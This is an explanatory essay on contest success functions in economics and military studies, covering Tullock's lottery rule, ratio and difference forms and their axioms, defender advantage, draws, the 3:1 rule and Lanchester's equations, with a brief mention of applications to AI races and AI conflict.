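# Contest success functions: from troop numbers in ground invasions to conflict between AI systems

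## What is a contest success function?

A contest success function is a rule for calculating the outcome of a conflict from what each side puts into it. The inputs might be soldiers, money or hours of work, and the outcome might be a chance of winning, a share of whatever the sides are fighting over, or the number of troops that get through a defended line. Economists use these functions, which they also call technologies of conflict, to study wars, lawsuits, elections and lobbying. Scholars of international security use them to work out whether a new weapon would help attackers more than defenders. More recently, a few philosophers and economists have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), including possible future conflicts between AI systems.

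When one side attacks and the other defends, the general form is short. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, write it as

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment, and S is a measure of how well the attack goes. E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average if the same attack took place many times. F is the contest success function.

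For example, if each soldier defending a single point on a border stops two attackers before falling, the number of attackers who get through is the total number of attackers minus twice the number of defenders. If the result is zero or less, the line holds.

| | 400 attackers | 500 attackers | 600 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 defenders | 100 get through | 200 get through | 300 get through |
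| 200 defenders | 0 | 100 get through | 200 get through |
| 250 defenders | 0 | 0 | 100 get through |

This table, extended to every possible pair of force sizes, is the contest success function for that point on the border. Against 200 defenders, only the attackers beyond the first 400 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a rule of this kind for each point along a front, with an adjustable ratio in place of two to one, and build their model of a whole invasion from many such points.

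Whether a general should attack depends on the value of having 100 soldiers across the border and the harm of losing the other 400. The function includes neither, so the table isn't enough to decide.

### What the output can mean

In most economic work, the output of a contest success function is a chance of winning. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025), for example, defines the function as a mapping from contestants' efforts to their probabilities of winning. The simplest such function works like a lottery in which every soldier is one ticket. An army of 300 that meets an army of 200 holds 300 of the 500 tickets, so it wins with probability 0.6. In *Economics of Conflict*, Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas (2007) require that each side's chance lie between 0 and 1, that the two chances add up to 1, and that a side's chance rise with its own weapons and fall with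 its opponent's. Some versions allow a draw, in which case the two chances of winning add up to less than 1.

The same 0.6 can also stand for a share of the prize. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Jack Hirshleifer (1989) says the formula's result can be read as a probability of winning if the winner takes everything, or as a share if the sides can divide the prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) treats it as a share because competing firms, for instance, usually split a market.

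The two readings, a chance of winning the prize and a certain share of it, are worth the same to a side that cares only about averages. A 60 percent chance at a prize of 100 and a certain 60 both average 60. But most governments would find a 40 percent chance of losing their whole territory worse than a certain loss of 40 percent of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list this dislike of risk among the reasons rivals might prefer a settlement to a fight. An analyst who treats a chance as a share therefore assumes that the sides are indifferent to risk.

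Other outputs count something physical, as in the border example. For an attempt to seize land, Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest the area captured, its economic value, or a plain yes or no for whether the attack succeeded. For a cyberattack, they count the software flaws that the attacker finds and the defender has missed. These measures can give different results for the same campaign. An army that overruns a large desert but never reaches the country's one port scores high on area and low on value. In their invasion model, Garfinkel and Dafoe use the size of the force that breaks through, because a bigger force behind the lines can usually take more ground and hit the remaining defenders from the side and rear. This is a reasonable stand-in for what the attacker wants, but it would be a poor measure for an attacker whose aim was a single building in the capital.

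### Certain results and chances

A rule is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same result. The border rule is deterministic because 100 attackers always get through when 500 face 200 defenders. The engineer Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat are a more famous example. In his model, 201 soldiers always beat 200 equally good ones. As Hirshleifer points out, the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win.

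A rule is probabilistic if the inputs determine only each side's chance of winning. In the lottery, a side with 201 soldiers against 200 wins with probability 201/401, or about 50.1 percent. The extra soldier, who would decide the battle in Lanchester's model, raises the chance of winning by about an eighth of a percentage point.

The formula is probabilistic, but it is just as exact as a deterministic rule. Given forces of 300 and 200, it always returns 0.6 as the larger side's probability of winning, although the winner can vary from one battle to the next.

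Garfinkel and Dafoe's E[S] covers both kinds of rule, but as an average it doesn't show how much the outcome can vary. An expected 100 soldiers through the line could mean 100 for certain, or an even chance of 200 or none. If the attacker needs at least 150 to hold a bridgehead, the attack is certain to fail in the first case and has an even chance of succeeding in the second. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a deterministic yes-or-no rule is often a useful simplification, but that it suits some attacks badly, such as an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure with cyberattacks, where both luck and partial success matter.

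A model can make the outcome of a contest more or less dependent on chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The gap in capability between the states affects which is likely to win, and a separate parameter represents how uncertain the technology is. As that parameter approaches zero, the race becomes deterministic. Hirshleifer similarly treats Lanchester's rule as the limit of a probabilistic formula as the larger force's advantage grows without bound.

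### How to measure what each side puts in

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways to measure investment. The first is by resources, usually money. The second is by capability, for example in Armored Division Equivalents, a unit that adjusts the size of a force for its quality. The third is by the utility each side loses by investing, in the economist's sense of how well off someone is by their own standards. Lost utility often matters most for strategy because it determines how much a side is willing to invest, but it is hard to measure. Money is easier to count, but analysts may need extra assumptions to relate it to anyone's decisions.

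The function depends on whether effort is measured in weapons or in money. Suppose that two countries fight under the lottery rule, so that each country's chance of winning is its share of all the tanks, and that one country pays twice as much per tank as the other. The rule is symmetric in tanks, because equal numbers give equal chances. It is asymmetric in dollars, even though the fighting is the same, because a budget that buys 100 tanks for one country buys only 50 for the other. If both spend that budget, the country with cheaper tanks wins two times in three. Garfinkel and Skaperdas put weapons into the function and treat their cost separately, so a country can be at a disadvantage even when the technology of conflict favors neither side.

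If a rich country and a poor one each spend a billion dollars on the same tanks, they add the same force to the battlefield, but the poor country may have given up its hospitals to buy them. If the function's input were lost utility, the poor country's investment would count as larger.

### From lobbying to war

The idea grew out of a puzzle about monopolies. By the 1960s, economists had estimated how much tariffs and monopolies cost society, and the estimates were surprisingly small. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, one estimate for the United States in the 1950s put the loss from monopoly at around 0.1 percent of national product. Tullock took up the puzzle in his 1967 paper, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*.

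Tullock saw that people spend real resources to win transfers, which leave one person poorer and another richer by the same amount. Economists had been treating the money a monopolist takes from customers as such a transfer, without counting what people spent to win it. If two firms each spend 25 on lobbyists to win a licence worth 100, 50 worth of skilled work goes into deciding who gets it. Theft has the same structure, since burglars put effort into breaking in and owners put money into locks. Economists now call this rent-seeking, a term someone else coined later. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) credits Tullock with the first quantitative principle about the social cost of lobbying and favor-seeking.

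To work out how much the firms would spend, an economist needs a rule for how spending affects the chance of getting the licence. In 1980, Tullock proposed the lottery with an added exponent, which controls how strongly extra spending affects that chance. This rule became the standard choice in research on rent-seeking.

In a 1989 paper, Hirshleifer argued that the rule applies well beyond lobbying, to military battles, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and even rivalries between siblings, because success in each depends on what the parties commit relative to one another. He also argued that Tullock's formula, in which only the ratio of the two efforts matters, was just one option, and that a rule based on the difference between them fits some conflicts better.

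Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit Hirshleifer with the name "technologies of conflict", which comes from an analogy with production. A production function gives the number of loaves a bakery makes from given amounts of flour, labor and oven time. A technology of conflict likewise turns weapons into wins and losses. Doubling all of a bakery's inputs produces more bread because they work together, but opposing armies' weapons work against each other. If both armies double under the lottery rule, from 300 against 200 to 600 against 400, their chances of winning stay at 60% and 40%. Both countries have paid for a larger army without becoming more likely to win, which is the same kind of waste Tullock described in lobbying.

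Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed this work in the *Handbook of Defense Economics* in 2007. They use the technology of conflict as the common starting point for questions about how much countries arm, when they settle, whether they trade with rivals and how alliances form. They also note that the economist Trygve Haavelmo had already modeled the choice between producing goods and seizing them from others in 1954, but they judge that his work on the subject had no discernible influence.

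### The offense-defense balance, and the turn to AI

The offense-defense balance is how effective resources are when used for attack rather than defense. It favors offense when an attacker can overcome a defender with few resources, and defense when the attacker needs several times as many as the defender. At the border point above, it favors defense, since an attacker needs more than two soldiers for every defender.

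The term "offense-defense balance" comes from military studies, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes in applying it to computer security, and its meaning has since broadened. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds writers using it for the temptation to attack, the amount of damage, the vulnerability of the target and the difficulty of the task, and concludes that a single definition is probably not feasible or even desirable. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly hold that a balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so the same two armies might have one balance for border raids and another for conquest. They treat the balance as a partial description of a contest success function. This seems the best way to keep the term precise, because anyone who writes down the function has to specify what counts as investment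 and what counts as success.

People who think about AI conflict took up contest success functions largely because no war between advanced AI systems has taken place. Any claim about who would win one has to rest on stated assumptions, and a contest success function is a compact way to state them. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether one AI system would end up disabling all its rivals or several would survive side by side. The answer depends on whether an attack would succeed, which they determine with a deterministic rule that compares how long attack and defense take. Garfinkel and Dafoe worried that progress in AI and robotics could in effect multiply the weapons that armies field and the software flaws that hackers find, on both sides at once, and it was unclear whom that would help. Newer work applies the same mathematics to market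 competition and computer security. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies competing for a market prize, with the date at which each company reaches its goal as the input. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a Tullock-type rule for the chance that an attacker with AI tools breaches a defended computer system. In both of these models, the competitors are people and companies rather than the AI systems themselves.

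## Which formulas are used, and what does each assume?

Most models of conflict use one of two formulas. Let A be the attacker's force, D the defender's force and P the attacker's chance of winning. The ratio form is

P = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

Only the ratio of the two forces affects the result. The lottery rule is the case where m = 1. The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter: the larger it is, the more surely the bigger force wins. The difference form is

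P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Only the gap between the forces affects this result, and k sets how much each extra soldier in the gap is worth.

Suppose 30,000 troops attack 10,000. The ratio form gives the attacker a 0.75 chance of winning at m = 1 and a 0.90 chance at m = 2. The difference form, with k = 0.1 per thousand troops, gives about 0.88. The values 0.90 and 0.88 are so close that an analyst could hardly tell from one battle which formula was right. If both armies doubled in size, the ratio form would still give 0.90 at m = 2, but the difference form would give about 0.98.

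| | 30,000 against 10,000 | 60,000 against 20,000 | 50,000 against 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Difference form, k = 0.1 per thousand | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Doubling both armies does not change the ratio form's value, but it widens the gap from 20,000 to 40,000 troops, which raises the difference form's value to 0.98. Adding 20,000 troops to each side lowers the ratio form's value and leaves the difference form's unchanged.

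Names for the formulas vary between authors. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) calls the second formula the logit form and uses "difference form" only for a linear rule, in which a side's chance of winning is a starting value plus a term for its own effort minus a term for its opponent's. Economists have used the linear rule for lawsuits, lobbying and political campaigns rather than for war.

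### The axioms behind each formula

In this literature, an axiom is a general property that a modeler thinks any sensible rule should have. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) shows which axioms lead to which formula.

Both formulas assume that the sides' chances of winning add up to 1, that more effort helps the side that makes it, and that if two sides swap armies, they also swap chances. The key axiom they share is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means a third party's forces have no effect on how two others fare against each other.

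If three armies of 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 fight under the lottery rule, their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the army of 20,000 stays at home, the other two have chances of 3/4 and 1/4. The largest army is three times as likely to win as the smallest in both cases, as independence requires. Real wars can violate this axiom. If the army of 20,000 were stationed on the smallest army's border and always attacked it first, its presence would change the odds between the other two.

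Together these axioms imply that every army has a score, which depends only on its own size, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the total of all the scores:

P = f(A) / (f(A) + f(D))

*Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* proves this result by comparing every other army with one army of fixed size. Each army's score is its odds of beating that fixed army in a two-sided fight. Independence guarantees that these odds stay the same when all the armies fight at once, so each army's chance of winning must be proportional to its score.

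One more axiom determines the function f. For the ratio form, it is scale invariance, which means that nobody's chance changes if every army grows by the same multiple. Doubling an army must then multiply its score by the same factor whatever its size, because otherwise doubling every army could shift the odds. The only continuous increasing functions with this property for every multiple are powers, such as x^m, where doubling the army multiplies its score by 2^m.

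The difference form uses the axiom of translation invariance, which means that nobody's chance of winning changes if every army gains the same number of troops. Adding a thousand troops must then multiply an army's score by the same factor whether it started with five thousand or fifty thousand. Exponential functions, e^(kx), have this property. Putting them into the formula for P and dividing top and bottom by e^(kA) gives the difference form.

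The two formulas differ in how they treat reinforcements. The ratio form assumes that an army of 30,000 facing 10,000 has the same chance of winning if both sides double, to 60,000 and 20,000. The difference form assumes that its chance stays the same if both sides gain 20,000 troops, making it 50,000 against 30,000. It's possible to accept neither assumption, and *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of rules that satisfy a weighted mixture of the two, with Skaperdas's formulas as special cases.

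The proofs need at least three contestants, as *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* points out, and the economist Blavatskyy has published counterexamples for two. Independence rules nothing out in a war between two countries because there is no third party. For example, one could take the logarithm of A/D and look up the chance of winning on a normal bell curve. This rule treats the sides alike, rewards extra troops and gives the same chance if both armies double, but it isn't the ratio form for any m. It gives 0.86 for 30,000 troops against 10,000. The axioms therefore give a good reason to use the ratio form in a war with three or more sides, but a weaker one when there are only two.

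### Giving the defender an advantage

Interchangeable sides are a poor assumption when one army is dug in on a hill and the other has to climb it. Riis and Clark (1997), in a note also called *Contest success functions*, drop that axiom and keep independence and scale invariance. The result is the ratio form with a weight on each side. If the attacker's weight is 1 and the defender's is w, the formula becomes

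P = A^m / (A^m + wD^m)

When w is above 1, the defender has an advantage that doesn't come from numbers. With w = 3, an attacker of equal size wins one time in four, whatever m is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that the defender typically, but not always, has the advantage, and a w below 1 covers the exceptions. Outside war, w can also apply to trials, where Jia and colleagues note that the side arguing for the truth may need less effort to persuade a court.

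The weight w can mislead a reader who takes it for a number of troops, because the number of attackers needed to match a fortified defender depends on both w and m. With w = 3 and m = 1, the attacker needs three times the defender's force for an even chance, so 30,000 attackers against 10,000 defenders have a 0.5 chance of winning. With w = 3 and m = 2, the attacker needs only about 1.7 times the defender's force, and the same 30,000 attackers have a 0.75 chance.

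### Adding luck to strength

One can also derive the formulas from a model in which each army's effective strength on the day of battle depends on its size and on chance, and the army with the greater effective strength always wins. The resulting formula depends on how chance affects effective strength.

Luck might multiply an army's strength. Bad weather or a collapse in morale could make 30,000 soldiers fight like 15,000, and a surprise could make them fight like 60,000. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace this derivation of the ratio form to an exercise in a 1992 book by Hirshleifer and Riley. In the exercise, each side's luck is an independent draw from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If average luck is 1, the attacker's effective strength exceeds any level y with probability e^(−y/A). The defender's effective strength has probability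 density (1/D)e^(−y/D) at y. Averaging the attacker's chance over every level the defender might reach gives

P = ∫ (1/D) e^(−y/D) e^(−y/A) dy = (1/D) / (1/D + 1/A) = A / (A + D)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is the lottery rule.

Other values of m require a different kind of luck. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports a proof by Jia that uses the inverse exponential distribution, in which the chance that luck falls below z is e^(−z^(−m)), apart from a scale factor. This distribution narrows as m rises, so luck matters little when m is high. When more than two sides fight, no other distribution of independent multiplying luck produces the ratio form. A modeler who uses such luck to explain the formula in a three-way war is therefore assuming this particular distribution, for which I know of no battlefield evidence.

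Luck might instead add or subtract a number of troops. If it follows the extreme value distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the result is the difference form. With k = 0.1 per thousand troops, each army's luck has a standard deviation of about 12,800 troops. Luck from a normal distribution with the same spread would give the attacker a chance of 0.86 instead of 0.88. The normal version has no simple formula, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas think is why the conflict literature has not used it.

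Under the difference form, the spread of 12,800 is the same for every army. Luck would far outweigh the difference in troop numbers in a battle of 2,000 against 1,000, but would hardly matter in a war of two million against one million. Under the ratio form, the effect of luck grows in proportion to the army's size. That seems right for a storm or a broken code, which can affect every soldier at once. But if each soldier had good or bad luck independently, most of it would cancel out, and the total effect would grow only with the square root of the army's size, which is faster than under the difference form but slower than under the ratio form.

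The lottery rule can also be derived from research contests. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which firms run separate trials, each trial produces a design of random quality, and the firm with the best design wins the patent. If one firm runs 30 trials and its rival runs 10, each of the 40 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability 30/40. The ratio form with m = 1 follows exactly from how this contest works. It's less obvious that soldiers resemble trials, since an army fights together and doesn't win by having the single best soldier.

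### When luck disappears

In the ratio form, the larger side's chance of winning approaches 1 as m grows. The odds in the attacker's favor are (A/D)^m, and any number above 1 grows without limit as its exponent rises. The table shows the attacker's chance of winning against 10,000 defenders.

| Attackers | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
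| 30,000 | 0.75 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

As m grows without bound, the bigger army always wins, and equal armies have equal chances. Economists call this limit an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder takes the prize and the losers still pay their bids. As m approaches zero, each army's chance of winning approaches one half, whatever its size. The difference form has the same two limits as k grows without bound or approaches zero.

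The defender's weight w doesn't survive the journey to the limit. At m = 1, a weight of 3 means that the attacker needs three times the defender's force for an even chance. At m = 20 it needs only about 6 percent more, and in the limit any numerical lead is enough. To keep the advantage, one has to multiply the defender's troops by their effectiveness before applying the exponent:

P = A^m / (A^m + (2D)^m)

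With an effectiveness of 2, each defender counts as two soldiers at every value of m. As m grows without bound, the attacker wins exactly when it has more than twice the defender's force, which is the same threshold as at the border point where each defender stops two attackers. For any single value of m, the advantage can be written as either an effectiveness or a weight. For example, an effectiveness of 2 at m = 2 equals a weight of 4. But if an analyst changes m to see how much luck matters, the two give different results, and a fixed weight does not keep the defender's position as strong as before.

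### What happens to a side with no forces

Hirshleifer objected to the ratio form because it makes an attacker who faces no defenders (D = 0) certain to win (P = 1), whether the attacker sends 30,000 soldiers or one. He thought this unrealistic for wars in which one side surrenders. A country might reasonably give up without a fight, even to an enemy it has no hope of appeasing, if it doesn't expect to lose everything. It might keep something because the victor still has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists.

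The difference form gives an undefended country facing 30,000 attackers about 5 percent. This is easier to accept as a share of the country's wealth than as its chance of winning a battle it doesn't fight. Hirshleifer allowed both readings. I think his objection is strong when the figure is a share of wealth but weak when it is a chance of winning, because an army that doesn't turn up should lose the battle.

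Hirshleifer also objected to where the ratio form makes extra troops matter most. He took the saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions to mean that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. The difference form has this property, because its curve is always steepest where the forces are equal, but the ratio form never does. When m is 1 or less, each extra soldier adds less than the one before. When m is 2 and there are 10,000 defenders, the curve is steepest at about 5,800 attackers, whose chance of winning is only 0.25. Hirshleifer cited curves from the Second World War that were steepest near equal forces, though evidence from one war can't settle the matter.

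He still expected the ratio form to suit clashes under close to ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form would suit wars in which the losers have somewhere to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted.

The difference form also has problems, because it ignores the relative size of the armies. With k at 0.1 per thousand, a lead of 10,000 troops gives the attacker a 0.73 chance of winning whether it outnumbers the defender eleven to one (11,000 against 1,000) or by 1 percent (1,010,000 against 1,000,000). A single soldier invading an undefended country has about a 50 percent chance, which is at least as strange as the certainty Hirshleifer disliked. And because k applies to a number of troops, a value that fits small battles may be useless for large ones, whereas the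 ratio form needs no adjustment for scale.

A head start can deal with the empty battlefield without giving up the ratio form entirely. It is a fixed amount that a side has in the contest before it makes any effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* gives each side a score of b + ax^m, where b is the head start, a is a weight like the defender's weight above, and x is the side's force. Suppose that m = 1, that both weights are 1, and that only the defender has a head start, worth 5,000 troops, because of its mountains and a hostile population. Then

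P = A / (A + D + 5)

with forces in thousands. A lone soldier has almost no chance against the undefended country, and 30,000 soldiers have a 0.86 chance. Against 10,000 defenders the 30,000 have a 0.67 chance, which rises to 0.71 when both armies double and approaches the lottery's 0.75 as they keep growing. For a ground war, this looks to me like a better repair than switching to the difference form.

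The paper derives the head start from a weaker version of scale invariance. It measures the opponent's effect on each side's chance of winning by comparing that chance with what it would be if the opponent were inactive. It requires only that the relative size of these effects stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number. Ordinary scale invariance requires the chances themselves to stay the same, which rules out a head start.

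The ratio form remains the standard choice despite Hirshleifer's criticisms. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience. In several common models of how much each side would spend, the difference form has no equilibrium in which both sides choose definite amounts.

### Allowing for a draw

Both formulas always produce a winner, but many battles leave the armies roughly where they started. Blavatskyy's solution is to add a constant to the bottom of the fraction. With m = 1 and forces in thousands, it might be

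P = A / (10 + A + D)

The attacker with 30,000 troops now wins with probability 0.6, the defender with 10,000 wins with probability 0.2, and they draw with probability 0.2. Jia and Skaperdas suggest thinking of the constant as a third army of fixed size, belonging to nature, whose victory means a draw. Unlike a head start, the constant doesn't give a side without troops any chance of winning.

An alternative by Jia goes back to the story about luck. A side wins only if its effective strength beats its opponent's by a large enough margin, and anything closer is a draw. In the ratio form with m = 1, if the winner must be at least twice as strong on the day, the chances are

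Attacker wins: A / (A + 2D)

Defender wins: D / (D + 2A)

For the same armies, the attacker wins with probability 0.6, the defender with probability 0.14, and they draw with probability 0.26.

The two versions differ in what happens when both armies double in size. With nature's army fixed at 10,000, the chance of a draw falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and it almost vanishes between very large armies. With a required margin, it stays at 0.26. The idea that big armies rarely draw fits poorly with the Western Front in the First World War, where millions of soldiers spent years in stalemate. For wars on that scale, the required margin seems the safer assumption.

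### A war made of many battles

In *Clausewitz on Auctions*, Häfner (2012) derives the ratio form without assuming any luck in the fighting. He models war as a tug-of-war, in which the sides fight a series of battles until one has won n more than the other.

In each battle, each side sends one randomly chosen fighter. Fighters differ in how much they care about winning the war, and each knows his own motivation but not his opponent's. Each chooses how hard to fight, and his effort is multiplied by his side's material strength. The side with the higher product always wins the battle, and neither fighter recovers the effort he spent. The outcome is uncertain only because neither fighter knows whom the other side has sent.

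Häfner works out the efforts at which each side is responding best to the other. A side's overall strength is its material strength times the highest motivation its fighters can have. Its chance of winning a battle is then its overall strength divided by the two sides' combined overall strength, as in the lottery. This chance is the same in every battle, even though the fighters try hardest when the stronger side is close to losing the war. At any point in the war, winning a battle improves one side's prospects by exactly as much as it worsens the other's, so both sides' efforts rise and fall together and the odds stay the same.

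Suppose one side is three times as strong as the other, so that it wins each battle with probability 3/4, and the war ends when either side is two battles ahead. When the sides are level, the stronger side wins the next two battles with probability 9/16 and loses both with probability 1/16. Otherwise each side wins one and they are level again, so the stronger side wins nine wars for every one it loses, a probability of 0.90. The ratio form gives the same probability for a three-to-one advantage at m = 2. Häfner shows that, in general, the exponent equals n, the lead in battles that a side needs to win the war.

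This shows that a deterministic rule for each battle can produce a probabilistic rule for the whole war. It also gives the decisiveness parameter, m, a meaning that an analyst could look for in historical wars. If one victory settles the war, m is 1 and the weaker side has a fair chance. If a side must get ten battles ahead, a small advantage in each battle adds up, so a side that wins 60 percent of battles wins about 98 percent of such wars.

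The result depends on strong assumptions. Motivation has to be spread evenly between zero and its maximum, and both sides need an endless supply of fighters. Most importantly, a side that is defeated loses ground in the tug-of-war but no strength, so an army that has lost five battles enters the sixth as strong as it started. Real armies lose soldiers and equipment as they fight, which changes the odds of the next battle.

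## How do battle models turn troop numbers into outcomes?

Soldiers had rules for predicting battles long before economists wrote contest success functions. The simplest gives the ratio of attackers to defenders that an attack needs to succeed. Lanchester's equations track losses on both sides as the fighting goes on. A third approach accounts for the length of the front, which the formulas so far leave out.

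### The 3:1 rule

According to the 3:1 rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's force. The ratio form expresses this by giving each defender an effectiveness of 3, which makes the odds even at three to one. But people interpret the rule differently. One history of the Battle of Kursk, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *The 3-to-1 Rule in Recent History Books* (2018), treats three to one as what an attacker needs to have any chance of success. A 2014 US Army manual gives defenders a better than even chance against three times their strength. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, takes the rule to mean even odds, and only when the defender has prepared positions on good ground. The military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose estimates the Dupuy Institute reprints, thought a defensive position could multiply a force's strength by about 1.3 to more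 than 3. By his estimates, the 3:1 rule fits strong positions but overstates the advantage of weak ones.

The three-to-one rule applies to a single point of attack, and the ratio between two whole armies can be much lower. Suppose a defender spreads 10,000 troops evenly over ten sectors. An attacker with 10,000 troops can send 3,000 into each of two sectors and hold the other eight with 500 each. The attacker then outnumbers the defender three to one in the two sectors it attacks, although the armies are the same size.

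Davis applies a stricter test, asking when both sides would lose the same fraction of their whole armies. He assumes that defenders on good ground have the full 3:1 advantage and that the quiet sectors see little fighting. In the example, the attacker would then need about 5,800 troops in each of its two main sectors and 15,600 altogether, a ratio of 1.56 to 1. Davis's own cases, which also allow for reserves, give ratios between 1.2 and 2.1. If the battle lasts long enough for the defender's troops to arrive from the quiet sectors, the attacker loses its advantage and needs a higher ratio.

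The difference between a sector and a whole theater of war mattered in the 1980s, when Western analysts argued over whether NATO could stop an invasion by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (Kupchan, 1989) cites an estimate that after 100 days of mobilization the Pact would have 81 Armored Division Equivalents in central Europe and NATO would have 46, a ratio of 1.76 to 1. If NATO could hold at any ratio below 3 to 1, it needed 27 and had 19 to spare. If it could hold only below 1.5 to 1, it needed 54 and was 8 short. The political debate in the United States was about adding or removing one or two division equivalents.

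The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the 3:1 rule to argue that the Soviets could not win quickly. In 1988 the analyst Joshua Epstein responded by citing nine battles in which, he said, attackers had broken through with less than a 3:1 advantage. Mearsheimer replied that Epstein had used bad data and ignored surprise and troop quality. He recalculated the ratios with a formula of Dupuy's that accounts for such factors, and found that seven of the nine were above 3:1 and the other two were close to it. Epstein objected that Mearsheimer had not explained how to make these adjustments.

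Kupchan concludes that the nine battles do not clearly refute the rule, but that Mearsheimer's defense of it changed what the rule measures. This seems right, and it makes the rule seriously harder to use. A planner can count an enemy's divisions before a war, but surprise and fighting skill are much easier to score once the result is known, when an analyst can choose scores that make the rule fit almost any battle.

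Christopher Lawrence runs the Dupuy Institute, which collects data on historical battles. He tested the Army manual's claim against 189 engagements from the Second World War. The figures in the table come from the institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019).

| Fighting | Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1944 | 0.55 to 1.01 | 5 | 100% |
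| | 1.15 to 1.88 | 48 | 21% |
| | 1.95 to 2.56 | 21 | 10% |
| | 2.71 and above | 42 | 0% |
| Germans attacking Soviets, 1943 | 0.63 to 1.06 | 5 | 20% |
| | 1.18 to 1.87 | 17 | 6% |
| | 1.91 and above | 21 | 0% |
| Soviets attacking Germans, 1943 | 0.40 to 1.05 | 10 | 70% |
| | 1.20 to 1.65 | 11 | 50% |
| | 1.91 to 2.89 | 9 | 44% |

None of the 42 western attacks at 2.71 to 1 or better failed, whereas the manual implies that more than half of those near three to one should have. Even the Soviets, who did worst, won half of their attacks at well under two to one. Lawrence calls the manual's statement false, and it does look badly wrong as a claim about history.

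The table is weaker evidence about what would happen to an attack chosen at random, because generals choose their attacks. A commander with a three-to-one advantage will attack a weak position but may wait for more troops or go around a fortress, so the table underrepresents the attacks most likely to fail. The Dupuy Institute found that in 20 engagements since 1945, attackers with between 0.54 and 0.97 troops per defender won 75 percent of the time. They probably attacked despite being outnumbered because they knew they had better troops or the advantage of surprise.

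### Lanchester's equations

The 3:1 rule predicts the likely winner but not how many soldiers the winner will have left. Lanchester's equations give both. Let A and D be the numbers of attackers and defenders still fighting, and let α and β measure how deadly each attacker and each defender is.

Suppose first that the soldiers can't see individual enemies and fire into an area. More soldiers firing means more hits, but so does a larger number of targets in the area. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers:

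dA/dt = −βAD

dD/dt = −αAD

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dD = β/α, so the two sides' losses stay in a fixed proportion throughout the battle. This is called the linear law. If the soldiers are equally effective, each side loses one soldier for every one it kills, so when 1,000 troops fight 500 to the finish, 500 of the larger army survive.

Now suppose that every soldier can see the enemy and aims at a live target, moving on to another when that one falls. Extra targets no longer make a shot more likely to hit. Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

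dA/dt = −βD

dD/dt = −αA

Dividing again and rearranging gives αA dA = βD dD. Integrating from the starting forces, A₀ and D₀, gives

α(A₀² − A²) = β(D₀² − D²)

Under the square law, if 1,000 attackers fight 500 equally effective defenders until no defender is left, the number of surviving attackers is the square root of 1,000² − 500², or about 866. The attackers lose about 134 soldiers while killing 500.

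The first hours of the battle show why the losses are so uneven. If each soldier hits one enemy every ten hours, the 1,000 attackers hit about 100 of the 500 defenders in the first hour and lose about 50 of their own. The defenders lose 20 percent of their force and the attackers lose 5 percent. The second hour begins with 950 attackers against 400 defenders, so the attackers' advantage has grown from 2 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1.

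When the soldiers are equally good, the larger army wins under both laws, so a contest success function that gave only the winner would be the same for both. The laws differ in how many soldiers the winner loses and in how far quality can make up for numbers. If each defender is three times as deadly as each attacker, the attacker needs a three-to-one advantage in numbers for an even fight under the linear law, but only about 1.7 to one (the square root of three) under the square law. To make three to one the break-even point under the square law, Davis has to assume that each defender kills nine times as fast as each attacker.

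The square law also makes concentrating forces a large advantage. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, retells Lanchester's analysis of the naval battle of Trafalgar, with 40 British ships against 46 French. If the fleets fight all at once, the French destroy the British and have about 23 ships left. In Lanchester's version of Nelson's plan, the British cut the French line in two and send 32 ships against one half, which has 23. They destroy that half and keep the equivalent of about 22.2 ships. The other eight British ships meanwhile fight the remaining 23 French ships and lose, but reduce them to the equivalent of about 21.6. The British survivors then defeat these and have about five ships left.

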